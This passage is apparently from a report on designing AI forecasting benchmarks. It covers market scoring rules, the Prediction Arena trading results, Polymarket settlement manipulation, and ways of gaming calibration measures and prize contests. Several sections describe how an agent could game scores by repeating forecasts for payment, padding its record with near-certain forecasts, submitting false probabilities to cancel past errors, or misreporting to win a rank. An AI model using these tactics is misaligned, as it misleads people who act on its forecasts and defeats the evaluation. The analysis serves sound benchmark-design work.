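A single recorded price can also be wrong. Sempere and Lawsen quote a FiveThirtyEight article about a dubious 2017 poll that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a Stabenow win fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. If 78% was the right probability and a benchmark had recorded the price at its lowest point, an agent that kept forecasting 78% would have had an expected Alpha of 0.0225. Foresight Arena reduces this risk by choosing heavily traded markets. Averaging the price over the last hour would also help, although agents could gain a little from news that arrived during that hour.

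The deadline price is the best of the three choices if the round is short and agents can replace their forecasts until it closes. Those conditions limit the disadvantage of forecasting early, and the common deadline prevents agents from choosing a favorable price. If a benchmark has to accept forecasts at different times, its operators should choose the times and record the price when they request each forecast.

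## Paying for each improvement on the previous forecast

When a platform subtracts a market price from everyone's score, every agent that corrects the same error gets credit for it. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the market scoring rule, which pays only the first agent to correct it. All forecasters share a single standing forecast, which anyone can replace at any time. Once the outcome is known, each forecaster earns the score of their forecast minus the score of the one it replaced.

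### How the payments work

Suppose the shared forecast starts at 50% and the platform uses the log score. One forecaster moves it to 80%, another moves it to 99%, and a third submits 99% again.

| Change | Payment if Yes | Payment if No | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | +0.47 | −0.92 | +0.19 |
| 80% to 99% | +0.21 | −3.00 | +0.18 |
| 99% repeated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes that each forecaster believes the number they submit. For the first change, the calculation is

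0.8 × ln(0.80/0.50) + 0.2 × ln(0.20/0.50) = 0.19

Chen, Dimitrov, Hanson and colleagues (2010) point out in *Gaming Prediction Markets* that this is the relative entropy between the two forecasts, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the forecasts are identical and positive otherwise. A bot that submits 99% every minute on the last day therefore earns nothing once the shared forecast is 99%.

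The rule also limits what the organizer can lose. The score of the 80% forecast counts once as a payment to the first forecaster and once as a charge to the second, so it cancels. The organizer pays only the final forecast's score minus the starting forecast's score, which is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, on a question that starts at 50%. If each point is worth $100, the question costs at most about $69, however many agents take part.

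With a poor starting forecast, though, agents can earn rewards for stating the obvious. If an organizer starts every question at 50%, including one that everyone would put at 99%, the first agent to correct it has an expected reward of 0.64 without contributing any insight. Starting from a market price or a quick model forecast would avoid most of these unearned rewards.

### Racing to report the same news

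On the ten-day question, the first forecaster to report the Day 6 news has an expected payout of 0.19, and the first to report the near-certain answer on Day 10 has an expected payout of 0.44. The Day 10 figure includes the roughly one case in five in which the last day's news overturns an 80% or 20% forecast and the correction pays about 1.5. So about 70% of the total expected payout goes to whoever is quickest to report, on Day 10, what everyone is about to learn.

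An agent that arrives after the others have updated gains nothing, but one that watches for the result and submits a second before its rivals can take most of the money. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2020) warns that agents can use up the whole social benefit of a market by competing to be first. It designs markets that pay agents to provide information early enough to be useful, but no earlier. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014) starts from a related problem, that prices often become less useful as the outcome approaches. Closing the ten-day question after Day 9, before the final news, would leave only the 0.19 available for the Day 6 news.

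### When a forecaster gains by staying silent

As with scores measured against a crowd, a forecaster who can submit only once does best by being honest. Someone who can submit again also has to consider how others will respond. Researchers study this with the Alice-Bob-Alice game, in which Alice forecasts, then Bob, then Alice again.

*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) proves that Alice's best first forecast is the one that minimizes Bob's expected payment. If both are honest on their last turns, the final forecast contains everything they know, so Alice's first forecast can't change the total they are paid. Any reduction in Bob's payment therefore goes to Alice.

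Suppose Alice and Bob each have a source that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the sources make their mistakes independently. The shared forecast starts at 50%. Alice should report first, because her expected score is 0.193 if she reports immediately but only 0.126 if she waits and Bob reports before her. Bob would then earn the 0.193, and his forecast would already include much of the information her source provides.

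Now suppose the event happens only if two coins both land heads. Alice has seen one coin and Bob the other, and the shared forecast starts at 25%. Neither coin is very informative alone, but together they determine the outcome. The forecaster who reports second gets the larger payment, so Alice should wait.

| What Alice and Bob know | Alice's expected total if she reports first | Her expected total if she stays silent first |
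|---|---|---|
| Two separate 80% sources | 0.193 | 0.126 |
| One coin each, both must be heads | 0.216 | 0.347 |

In the coin example, Alice does better by staying silent whether her coin landed heads or tails. But while she waits, anyone reading the forecast sees 25%, even if she knows the event can't happen.

Alice might do better still by lying, if Bob believes her. Suppose her coin landed tails and forecasts must stay between 0.1% and 99.9%. She pretends it landed heads by moving the forecast to 50%, which loses her 0.41. If Bob's coin landed heads, he moves the forecast to 99.9%, and Alice earns 6.9 by moving it to 0.1%. Overall, she expects to earn about 3.0. Chen and colleagues call this bluffing. Bob would stop trusting a trader who always bluffed, so bluffing can last only if Alice does it unpredictably. With the two 80% sources, Alice would expect to lose 0.08 by lying, even if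 Bob believed her completely.

Ban gives an example in which new information keeps arriving. Each report of an unknown quantity x is equally likely to be x + ε or x − ε. Anyone who sees two different reports can average them to find x exactly. An expert who publishes a report on Sunday gives the public a 50% chance of working out x on Monday. By hiding it, the expert keeps a 75% chance of being the one to announce x on Tuesday.

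### When forecasters rush and when they delay

Chen and colleagues proved that when forecasters' information is independent given the outcome, reporting honestly and immediately is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing their own. In their example, the outcome is whether a manufacturer used good or poor materials, and each customer knows whether their own product broke in the first month. The chance of a break is 1% with good materials and 10% with poor ones. If you already knew the quality of the materials, one customer's experience wouldn't help you predict another's.

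They also proved that immediate honesty is not an equilibrium when the pieces of information are independent to begin with and together influence the outcome, as with the coins and, roughly, the votes in an election. In *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013) showed that in every equilibrium in such cases, each forecaster waits to reveal anything until everyone whose last turn comes earlier has finished.

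Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, generalized both results. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less once you have the other, like a barometer reading and a glance at the clouds. They are complements if each is worth more, like the temperature and the dew point, which indicate rain mainly when close together. If everyone's information is strongly substitutable, forecasters report as soon as they can in every equilibrium. If it is strongly complementary, they all delay as long as possible. If the information isn't strongly substitutable, then for some order of turns there is no equilibrium in which everyone reports immediately.

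Whether information counts as substitutable depends partly on the scoring rule, but Chen and Waggoner found that an organizer cannot, in general, pick a rule that makes everyone rush. Ban shows how much the rule can matter when people forecast a number, such as a company's earnings, from normally distributed information. Alice is honest and prompt under the log score unless her information is too strongly correlated with Bob's, while under the Brier score, honesty on her first turn is never her best strategy. The Brier result doesn't carry over to every yes-or-no question. With the two 80% sources, reporting first still scores 0.09 under the Brier score, compared with 0.04 for silence.

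These proofs assume that forecasters care only about their expected payment, that they know how everyone's information relates to the outcome, and that others can infer each forecaster's information from an honest forecast. The proofs by Chen and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues also fix the order of turns in advance and use the log score. Real platforms rarely meet these conditions. Gao and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Jian and Sami in which people behaved as the theory predicts when they knew the order of turns.

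None of this work tested AI agents. Most AI agents read the same news, and Chen and colleagues note that when traders all have the same information, the market becomes a race to use it first. Withholding is therefore more likely among agents with private data or unusually good analysis, whose forecasts readers would also most like to see early.

### Three ways to restore honesty

Ban compares three repairs to the market scoring rule.

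| Rule | Honest? | Prompt? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone the score of the final forecast | Yes | No | Agents that contribute nothing get the same reward |
| Allow one paid report each | Yes | No | Forecasters don't share later information |
| Give later forecasts less weight | Yes, if the weights fall fast enough | Yes, if the weights fall fast enough | Late news pays less |

Paying everyone for the final forecast gives Alice a reason to help Bob. But an agent can join, repeat the current forecast and collect the full reward, so the organizer pays more with every new entrant. That makes the rule a poor fit for open AI contests, where creating another entrant costs very little.

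To enforce single reports, Ban pays each forecaster the lowest of the payments their submissions earn. A second submission can only reduce the expected reward, so forecasters submit once and honestly. But they still choose when to submit, so in the coin example, Alice would wait for Bob. The organizer also has to check identities, because an operator with two accounts could report twice.

The third repair, discounting, reduces the payment for waiting. In the version proposed by Chen and colleagues, the platform multiplies the whole payment for a change by a factor that falls over time. If the factor is 1 on Alice's first turn and d on her second, silence in the coin example is worth 0.347d, averaged over heads and tails. This is less than the 0.216 from reporting first only if d is below 0.62, so the platform would have to cut later payments by more than a third. The platform can't distinguish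 withheld information from fresh news, so it would cut payments equally for both. Chen and colleagues show that discounting of this kind makes the forecast converge quickly on what the participants jointly know, but it doesn't rule out bluffing.

Ban's version weights each forecast's score by when the forecast was made, so a new forecast has a different weight from the one it replaces. If the weights fall steeply enough over time, honest and prompt reporting is an equilibrium for normally distributed information, unless Alice's and Bob's information is perfectly correlated. But this version rewards forecasters for repeating the current forecast. Log scores are negative, so replacing 80% at full weight with 80% at a slightly lower weight produces a small gain.

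Ban considers this a minor flaw, but it could be serious with bots, especially if the organizer follows Ban's suggestion of reducing the weight with every submission instead of over time. Suppose each submission lowers the weight by 1% and the shared forecast is a correct 80%. An agent that submits 80% another 100 times expects to earn 0.32, more than the 0.19 someone else expected for moving the forecast from 50% to 80%. Those repeats also reduce the weight for everyone after the agent to 37% of what it was. The version by Chen and colleagues is safer in a contest open to bots, because repeating a forecast still earns nothing.

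### Accuracy and trading profit

In a market run on Hanson's rule, moving the forecast is equivalent to buying shares until their price reaches the new probability, so trading profit measures accuracy. Large exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi instead match buyers with sellers, and a trader's profit there also depends on how much they stake, when they trade and what prices they can get.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* gives an example of a bad forecaster who makes money. The market price is 50%, the true probability is 60%, and the forecaster says 90%. The forecaster's squared error is 0.09 and the market's is 0.01, but the forecaster still earns 10 cents on average by buying a share worth 60 cents for 50 cents.

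A forecaster who is more accurate than the market can also lose money. In a three-way example from the same paper, the market prices are 80%, 10% and 10%, the forecaster says 64%, 32% and 4%, and the true probabilities are 10%, 10% and 80%. Both are badly wrong, but the forecaster has the better expected Brier score. If the forecaster bets according to the Kelly criterion, a popular formula for sizing bets, the expected loss is 28 cents per dollar staked. The paper proves that, with the Brier score, it is safer to buy or sell shares in proportion to the gap between forecast and price. In this example, that turns the expected loss into an expected profit, before trading costs.

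### Prediction Arena

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models by trading profit. Six leading models each received $10,000 to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and its own trading record, could search the web, and decided what to buy or sell. All six chose from the same 29 series of markets, and each could put at most 15% of its account into any one market. From February 9, the models also traded real money on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange. The main measure was account value, with each holding valued at the price the model could sell it for immediately.

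| Model | Kalshi return | Settled Kalshi positions won | Polymarket return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 30.9% | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 (checkpoint) | −20.0% | 51.9% | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 48.0% | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 41.0% | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 28.8% | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 15.4% | 0.00% |

Every model lost money on Kalshi. Grok 4.1 Fast, the worst performer on Kalshi, had the best return on Polymarket because it made no trades on Polymarket. Declining to trade may show good judgement, but the resulting return contains no information about the model's forecasts.

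Zhang and colleagues conclude that success depended mainly on accuracy. The Kalshi results only weakly support this. GLM-4.7 finished first although it won less than a third of its settled positions and never made more than $18.24 on any of them. The share of positions won is a poor measure of accuracy, since someone who buys contracts at 20 cents can win 30% of the time and make a good profit.

The ranking also depended on when the contest stopped. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on February 6. On February 11, it lost 9% of its account in a single session when several related positions fell together. It still led on February 14, with a loss of 4.4%, but by March 9 it was down 20% and had fallen behind GLM-4.7. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled Kalshi positions were in weather markets, so the contest largely tested weather forecasting.

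Trading costs make the comparison even less clear. Zhang and colleagues say the gap between buying and selling prices is often 2 to 5 cents, so a share bought at 50 cents may immediately be worth only 48. A model that frequently revises its forecast pays that cost repeatedly, even if each new probability is an improvement.

### Many small wins on near-certain contracts

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object that an agent can profit by betting aggressively on near-certain events without forecasting better than the market. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that buying a contract at 99 cents reveals almost nothing about a model's ability, but the profit still counts toward account value.

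Suppose an agent with $10,000 puts $500 into each of 20 unrelated contracts that cost 98 cents and have exactly a 98% chance of paying $1. Before fees, its expected profit is zero. But it has a 67% chance of winning all 20 bets and finishing with a 2% gain, better than any of the six models managed on either exchange. With three losses, it would be down 13%, which would still have put it first on Kalshi. Reliably detecting that the agent had no edge would take a benchmark with hundreds of such bets.

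Traders can earn a positive expected return on near-certain contracts without any forecasting skill. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, explain that buyers demand a discount because they can't use their money elsewhere until the exchange settles the contract. For months, the No side of Polymarket's "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" traded at around 96 cents. A trader who bought at that price earned about 4.2% for locking up money for most of a year, much like interest.

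Contracts sell at a smaller discount close to settlement, but buyers are paid sooner. Polymarket allows two hours for anyone to dispute a proposed result, so a contract can trade after everyone knows the answer. Buying at 99.9 cents one day before payment earns 0.1%, and reinvesting the proceeds this way every day for a year would earn 44%. Few traders could find enough contracts to do this, but an automated trader can search for them continuously.

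An agent designed to use its money efficiently will tend to choose these trades. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) ranks possible trades by expected return per 30 days. Under its formula, buying a contract that costs 97 cents and has a 99% chance of paying out tomorrow scores 62%. Buying one that costs 50 cents and has a 60% chance of paying out in 300 days scores 2%. The first trade corrects the market by two points on its last day, and the second corrects it by ten points most of a year ahead. The ranking makes sense for an investor, but it steers the agent away from the forecasts that would be most useful to readers.

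### Automated trading near the close

BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* reports that bots accounted for 5% of Polymarket wallets and 75% of trading volume, and that most winnings went to a small group of accounts that appeared to be automated. Those figures don't show how much of the profit came from late, near-certain trades. The more detailed evidence comes from contracts lasting only minutes, and much of it concerns exploits that have little to do with forecasting.

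Polymarket matches orders on its own system and then settles them on a blockchain. *Ghost-Filled Orders* (2026) examines cases in which a matched order failed to settle, which can let a trader see the outcome before the trade becomes final. Of the settlements that failed after five-minute Bitcoin markets had ended, 98% to 99% spared a trader a loss. That pattern is highly suspicious, although it doesn't prove that every failure was deliberate.

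Other traders seem to have changed the outcomes. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies short Polymarket contracts that settle on an asset's price, which a trader can try to push up or down just before the close. According to Bitcoin Magazine, when one side had a 90% to 100% chance and someone pushed the price against it, the result flipped 34% of the time, compared with 1% when nobody pushed. The study identified 821 likely manipulators, who took $8.2 million in the affected periods. An agent that routinely bought near-certain contracts in these markets would have lost money to them.

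Simulated trading can miss costs like these. In *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026), a system that copied successful Polymarket accounts gained $44 in simulated trading between October 13 and 24, 2026, but lost $3 after it began trading real money on October 19. This is only an illustration, because the two periods differ and the sums are tiny. Still, an organizer comparing forecasting ability should score agents' probabilities separately from their trades.

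## Calibration measures and forecasts added to repair a record

Someone who acts on a probability needs to know whether to take it at face value. Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they give. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes a large online retailer whose planners had learned to buy more than its uncalibrated forecasting model suggested. When the company switched to a model that was calibrated and much more accurate, it lost money until the planners adjusted.

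Calibration is worth measuring, but it is a poor basis for ranking. An agent can improve its measured calibration by adding easy forecasts, or by misstating later forecasts so that they cancel earlier errors.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. For each probability p that a forecaster used, it takes the gap between p and the share of those events that happened, then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts:

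ECE = sum over p of (nₚ / N) × |fₚ − p|

Here nₚ is the number of forecasts at p, fₚ is the share of them that came true, and N is the total number of forecasts. Lower values are better.

Forecasters rarely repeat the same probability often enough to test it well on its own, so benchmarks usually group forecasts into bins, such as 70% to 80%, and compare each bin's average forecast with its share of Yes outcomes. Opposite errors within a bin can cancel. If an agent says 72% about events that happen 60% of the time, and 78% about equally many events that happen 90% of the time, the bin's average forecast and Yes rate are both 75%, so its measured error is zero even though both kinds of forecast are wrong.

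Chance also affects ECE. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 50% about 100 unrelated events has an expected ECE of about 0.04, because the number that happen is rarely exactly 50. For 100 forecasts at 99%, the expected ECE is about 0.007. An honest forecaster who picks easy questions therefore looks better calibrated than an equally honest one who picks hard questions.

### Diluting a poor record

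Suppose an agent has made 100 forecasts at 80% and only 60 of the events happened. Its ECE is 0.20. It then finds 900 nearly certain events, says 99% about each, and 891 of them happen. The new ECE is

(100 × 0.20 + 900 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.02

The agent's measured error has fallen by 90%, but anyone who relies on one of its 80% forecasts is misled as badly as before. The same 900 answers would also dominate an average Brier score.

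Dilution takes even less effort if a platform counts every day's standing forecast as a separate observation. A single 99% forecast that stands for 200 days then adds 200 nearly perfect entries. A calibration plot still shows the bad 80% group as a separate point, so a reader can find the problem if the plot gives the number of forecasts in each bin.

### Repairing ten forecasts at 70%

An agent that can see its past results can cancel out its calibration errors as well as dilute them. Suppose it has made ten forecasts at 70% and only four of the events happened, three fewer than expected. It can then forecast ten more events that it knows will happen. If it reports 70% for all of them, its record at 70% becomes 14 out of 20, which is exactly 70%.

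| Record | ECE | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| First ten forecasts | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Followed by ten honest forecasts of 100% | 0.15 | 0.165 |
| Followed by ten false forecasts of 70% | 0 | 0.21 |

The false forecasts give the agent a perfect calibration record, while readers see a 70% forecast for events the agent knows are certain. The Brier score penalizes this, since each false forecast receives a penalty of 0.09 and an honest one would have received none.

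If all ten original events had happened, the agent could instead have repaired its record by forecasting 70% for events it knew would not happen. Four such forecasts would bring the record to 10 out of 14, or 71%.

To repair its calibration record, the agent needs earlier questions that resolve while it is still forecasting and later questions whose answers are nearly known. A platform that accepts late forecasts, made when the outcome is almost certain, provides plenty of these later questions.

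An agent that can stop whenever it likes can make its record look better calibrated even if all its forecasts are honest. Suppose it forecasts 50% on each of a series of independent events with even odds. After ten forecasts, there is about a 25% chance that exactly half of the events have happened. But there is about a 75% chance that the record is exactly balanced at some point during those ten forecasts, and the agent can stop at that point. The organizer can prevent this by fixing the number of forecasts in advance.

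### Calibration without knowledge

In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the events. Their result covers yes-or-no events forecast one at a time. The calibration error approaches zero as the number of forecasts grows, even if an adversary sees all the past forecasts and chooses each outcome to make the forecaster look bad.

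The forecaster has to choose some forecasts at random. As Foster and Hart explain, an adversary could defeat any predictable method by making it rain exactly when the forecast chance of rain is below 50%. The adversary can't do this if it has to choose the weather before it learns which number the forecaster drew.

*Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020) gives a simple example of how randomizing helps. Suppose an agent's 60% forecasts have come true too rarely and its 70% forecasts too often, each by at least one event. The agent then tosses a coin to choose between 60% and 70% for the next question, whatever it is about.

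- If the event happens, the 60% record improves by 0.4 events or the 70% record worsens by 0.3.
- If it doesn't happen, the 60% record worsens by 0.6 or the 70% record improves by 0.7.

Each possibility has a 50% chance, so the agent expects its total error to shrink by 0.05 events either way. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the agent corrects its past record instead of predicting anything.

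Foster and Hart suggest that good calibration is less impressive than it looks, because it is easy to achieve on yes-or-no questions and we shouldn't be surprised to see it often. FiveThirtyEight, the election and sports forecasting site, published a plot in which 107,962 forecasts of 10% came true 9% of the time. Foster and Hart don't accuse such forecasters of deliberate hedging. A forecaster with real knowledge should be able to show it on a score that methods that use no knowledge can't do well on.

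### Why honest forecasters can look worse

In their main theorem, Qiao and Valiant prove that an adversary can make any forecaster's total calibration error, the ECE multiplied by N, grow at least as fast as N^0.528. The previous lower bound was the square root of N, which comes from ordinary coin flips. To prove the stronger bound, they had to account for forecasters who improve their calibration by misreporting.

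One way to do this is to give the same forecast every time. Suppose there are 1,000 independent events in ten groups of 100, with true probabilities of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. An honest forecaster who knows these probabilities has an expected ECE of about 0.03, entirely from chance. A forecaster who says 55% for every event has an expected ECE of 0.01, because random deviations average out more in one large group than in ten small ones. The Brier score correctly ranks the honest forecaster higher, at 0.165 to 0.248 (lower is better).

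Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that this weakness is general. Under ECE and the other standard measures they examine, forecasters never increase their calibration error by replacing every forecast with the average of their forecasts.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This second forecast is much more useful and has a better Brier score (0.0085 versus 0.0099), but its ECE is worse (about 0.01 versus 0).

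### Measures that discourage misreporting

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) studies which measures reward honesty when forecasters see each outcome before making the next forecast. A measure is truthful, in the paper's sense, if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest, or nearly the lowest, expected error by reporting them. A useful measure should also approach zero for calibrated forecasts and stay above zero for miscalibrated ones.

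None of the existing measures they examined met all these requirements. Their main example repeats a block of three events: a coin toss, an event that certainly won't happen and one that certainly will. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the toss, but then says 50% again for whichever certain event offsets the toss's outcome. The strategic forecaster's expected calibration error (ECE) is exactly zero, while the honest forecaster's ECE rises with any imbalance between heads and tails.

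With 100 blocks, the honest forecaster's expected ECE is only about 0.013, so a well-calibrated forecaster has little to gain from adding forecasts to repair the record. The honest forecaster's ECE is much larger if the tosses use coins with slightly different biases and the platform doesn't group forecasts into bins. Each forecast is then its own group, and the ECE can't fall below 0.083 however many blocks there are.

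Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score are perfectly truthful, but they penalize even calibrated forecasters for uncertainty, so they don't measure calibration alone.

Haghtalab and colleagues therefore designed a measure that keeps each forecast with 50% probability, calculates a smoothed calibration error for those it keeps, and averages that error over all possible selections. Half the time, this selection separates a false forecast from the error it was meant to cancel, which removes most of the benefit. They prove that an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest that any strategy can achieve. The guarantee doesn't cover cases where the forecasts influence later events.

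Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, also study forecasts made one at a time, and add the further requirement that a low error must guarantee that people who act on the forecasts do nearly as well as if they had acted on the overall frequency of the event. They prove that no measure of calibration can offer this guarantee and be approximately truthful in every case. Their own measure comes close to doing both if small random changes affect the true probabilities.

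### Perfect honesty, but only in a batch

Hartline and colleagues found a perfectly truthful measure for a simpler setting, in which forecasters submit all their forecasts before seeing any outcomes and the events are independent. Their measure splits the forecasts into those below and those above a random dividing line between 0% and 100%. In each group, it squares the difference between the sum of the probabilities and the number of events that happened. It adds the two squares, divides by N² and averages the result over all possible dividing lines.

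Under this measure, honest forecasters have an expected error of

(1/N²) × [sum of q(1 − q) over all events]

where q is each event's true probability. Nothing the forecaster reports can change this term, and dishonest reports can only add to it. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to questions with more than two possible answers.

The measure still allows dilution. On the 100 bad forecasts at 80%, where the true chance is 60%, its expected value is 0.042. Adding the 900 honest forecasts at 99% lowers it to 0.0004. A truthful measure gives forecasters a reason to be honest about a given set of questions, but it doesn't stop them from choosing questions that make their record look better.

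The perfect guarantee does not extend to forecasts made one at a time. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no measure in that setting can be exactly truthful and also reliably separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts, even when the events are independent.

The difficulty comes from rare runs of bad luck. Suppose a forecaster faces ten coin tosses and then ten certain events, and none of the tosses lands heads, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. If the forecaster honestly gave heads a 50% chance each time, those 50% forecasts have come true zero times out of ten. Forecasting 50% for the ten certain events as well would bring the record to 10 out of 20, which looks perfectly calibrated. Any measure that gives better scores to calibrated records and ignores the order of forecasts therefore rewards lying, and the proof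 extends this result to measures that take order into account.

Gokul and colleagues construct measures under which the relative gain from lying shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows, so the remaining incentive can be tiny in practice. They start with an ordinary calibration error, subtract an allowance for luck and add a small multiple of the average Brier score. Even these measures rely partly on a proper score, the Brier score, to keep forecasters honest.

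### How AI benchmarks use calibration

The AI contests described earlier mostly rank agents by accuracy or profit, not calibration. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* says Prophet Arena also covers calibration, ForecastBench covers it partly, and FutureX doesn't cover it. The paper's own benchmark, FABench, measures accuracy with a rescaled Brier score and reports expected calibration error (ECE) separately.

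FABench shows that models with similar scores can differ much more in calibration. On its rescaled score, where always saying 50% earns 50 and perfection earns 100, GPT-6 Astra gets 58.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 gets 57.5. Their expected calibration errors (ECEs) are 0.058 and 0.110. All the models faced the same questions as of the same date, so neither could have improved its ECE by adding easy questions or making forecasts to offset old errors.

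With 287 independent questions spread evenly over FABench's ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected ECE of about 0.06 by chance alone. GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore consistent with perfect calibration, while Claude Opus 5.5 is probably miscalibrated. A leaderboard that ranked models by ECE differences of 0.01 or 0.02 would mostly reflect noise.

Calibration can also get worse while accuracy improves. When Qwen3.6-35B, the weakest of FABench's eight main models, could search, its accuracy score rose from 50.3 to 51.8, but its expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.125 to 0.139. *Pitfalls* recommends reporting calibration alongside the Brier and log scores.

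A proper score should decide the ranking. A calibration plot is most useful for diagnosis, on questions and forecast times that the organizer has fixed in advance. Each question should count once, and the plot should show how many forecasts are in each bin. Separate plots for different kinds of question can reveal problems that a combined plot hides, such as probabilities that are too high for events that can happen early. If every forecast is due before the first outcome, agents can't repair their records, though they can still improve their measured calibration by giving every question the same probability.

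The developer can then use the plot to improve the agent. If events that the agent calls 80% likely happen 60% of the time, reporting 60% instead would improve the expected Brier score on those questions from 0.28 to 0.24. Foster and Hart warn that a correction like this works only while the pattern of errors stays the same.

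## Prizes, visible standings and multiple entries

A proper score keeps forecasters honest only if they want the best expected score. If a contest pays only the top places, entrants want the best chance of winning a prize, and an honest forecast may not give them the best chance.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters compete for one prize on one question. The first believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second reports 90%. If the first forecaster honestly reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they report 95% instead, they win if it does happen, which raises their estimated chance of winning to 80%. Their expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.18, but the prize depends only on which forecaster scores better.

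### The last question of a tournament

Entrants who can see the standings can judge how much risk to take. Suppose two agents have one question left, the leader is ahead by 0.3 in total Brier score, and both believe the event has a 60% chance.

| Leader reports | Trailing agent reports | Trailing agent's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0% |
| 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 20%, copying the trailing agent | 20% | 0% |
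| 50% | Anything | 0% |

The trailing agent is certain to lose if it reports honestly. Reporting 20% instead lets it win if the event doesn't happen, but worsens its expected Brier score on the question from 0.24 to 0.40.

The leader can protect its lead by copying the other agent's forecast, so each agent would like to submit last. Sealed forecasts prevent the copying, but the leader can still protect its lead by reporting 50%. Its penalty is then 0.25 whatever happens, so no forecast by the other agent can close a gap of 0.3. If the other agent reports 20%, the average of the two forecasts is 35%, even though both agents believe 60%.

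The same incentives can arise near the end of a Metaculus bot tournament, where a developer who sees that their bot is behind could make its forecasts more extreme. There is no evidence that anyone has done so. An organizer can remove the opportunity by hiding the standings for the last few weeks or by collecting every forecast before the first question resolves.

### Contests in which strategy may have paid off

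The M6 competition, a year-long contest with a public leaderboard, shows how much an entrant could gain by reacting to the standings. In its investment challenge, teams chose portfolios before each of 12 four-week periods, and the organizers ranked them by return relative to volatility. Most teams mainly bet on prices rising.

In *M6 Investment Challenge*, Staněk (2024) calculated the best strategy for a team that cared only about finishing first. When it is ahead, it should hold similar positions to its rivals, so that market movements affect everyone alike. When it is far behind or running out of time, it should bet on prices falling, because it can't catch up by doing what the leader does.

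In simulations with 163 teams, this strategy won 1.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a team that chose its portfolio at random. A team skilled enough to earn almost double the market's return won only 1.5% of the time. The strategy's average return was lower than the random team's, and it often finished near the bottom.

The real results fit this pattern. Across the four quarters and the full year, 24 of the 25 top-five places went to teams that bet less on rising prices than the median team did. But similar teams also filled many of the lowest places, and the data don't show whether these teams were reacting to the leaderboard. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) found that participants took much more risk than their forecasts justified, and that some with poor forecasts got lucky.

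Andrew Landgraf, a statistician who won Kaggle's 2017 college basketball contest, is the best-documented winner who optimized for rank. Entrants gave a probability for every possible pairing of teams. According to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, Landgraf beat more than 440 competitors by modeling both the games and what rivals were likely to submit.

The blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017) explains the method, reproducing part of Kaggle's interview with Landgraf. Landgraf simulated the tournament and the rival entries 10,000 times, then looked for the submission that finished in the top five most often. The optimized submission had an estimated 25% chance of a top-five place, compared with 15% for honest probabilities.

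That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of misreporting, because the 25% came from two entries. If two unrelated entries each had a 15% chance of finishing in the top five, there would be a 28% chance that at least one did. Landgraf's entries were related, but having a second one could still explain much of the gain.

The evidence of cruder gambles is weaker. In a conference talk about Kaggle's 2015 basketball contest, Arfa (2015), whose team came 79th out of 341, said that most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had adjusted their predictions for a few games by hand.

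### Why more questions help

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament of five numeric questions to measure the incentive to misreport. A perfect predictor, who knew the exact distribution behind each answer, competed against 30 less accurate forecasters for a place in the top three.

| Strategy | Chance of a top-three place |
|---|---|
| Honest on all five questions | 13.5% |
| Distort one forecast | 16.2% |
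| Distort two forecasts | 17.3% |

Even the honest perfect predictor did only slightly better than the 9.7% expected by chance. Each result comes from 5,000 simulated tournaments, so the gain from distorting one forecast is too large to be noise, but the further gain from distorting a second could be noise.

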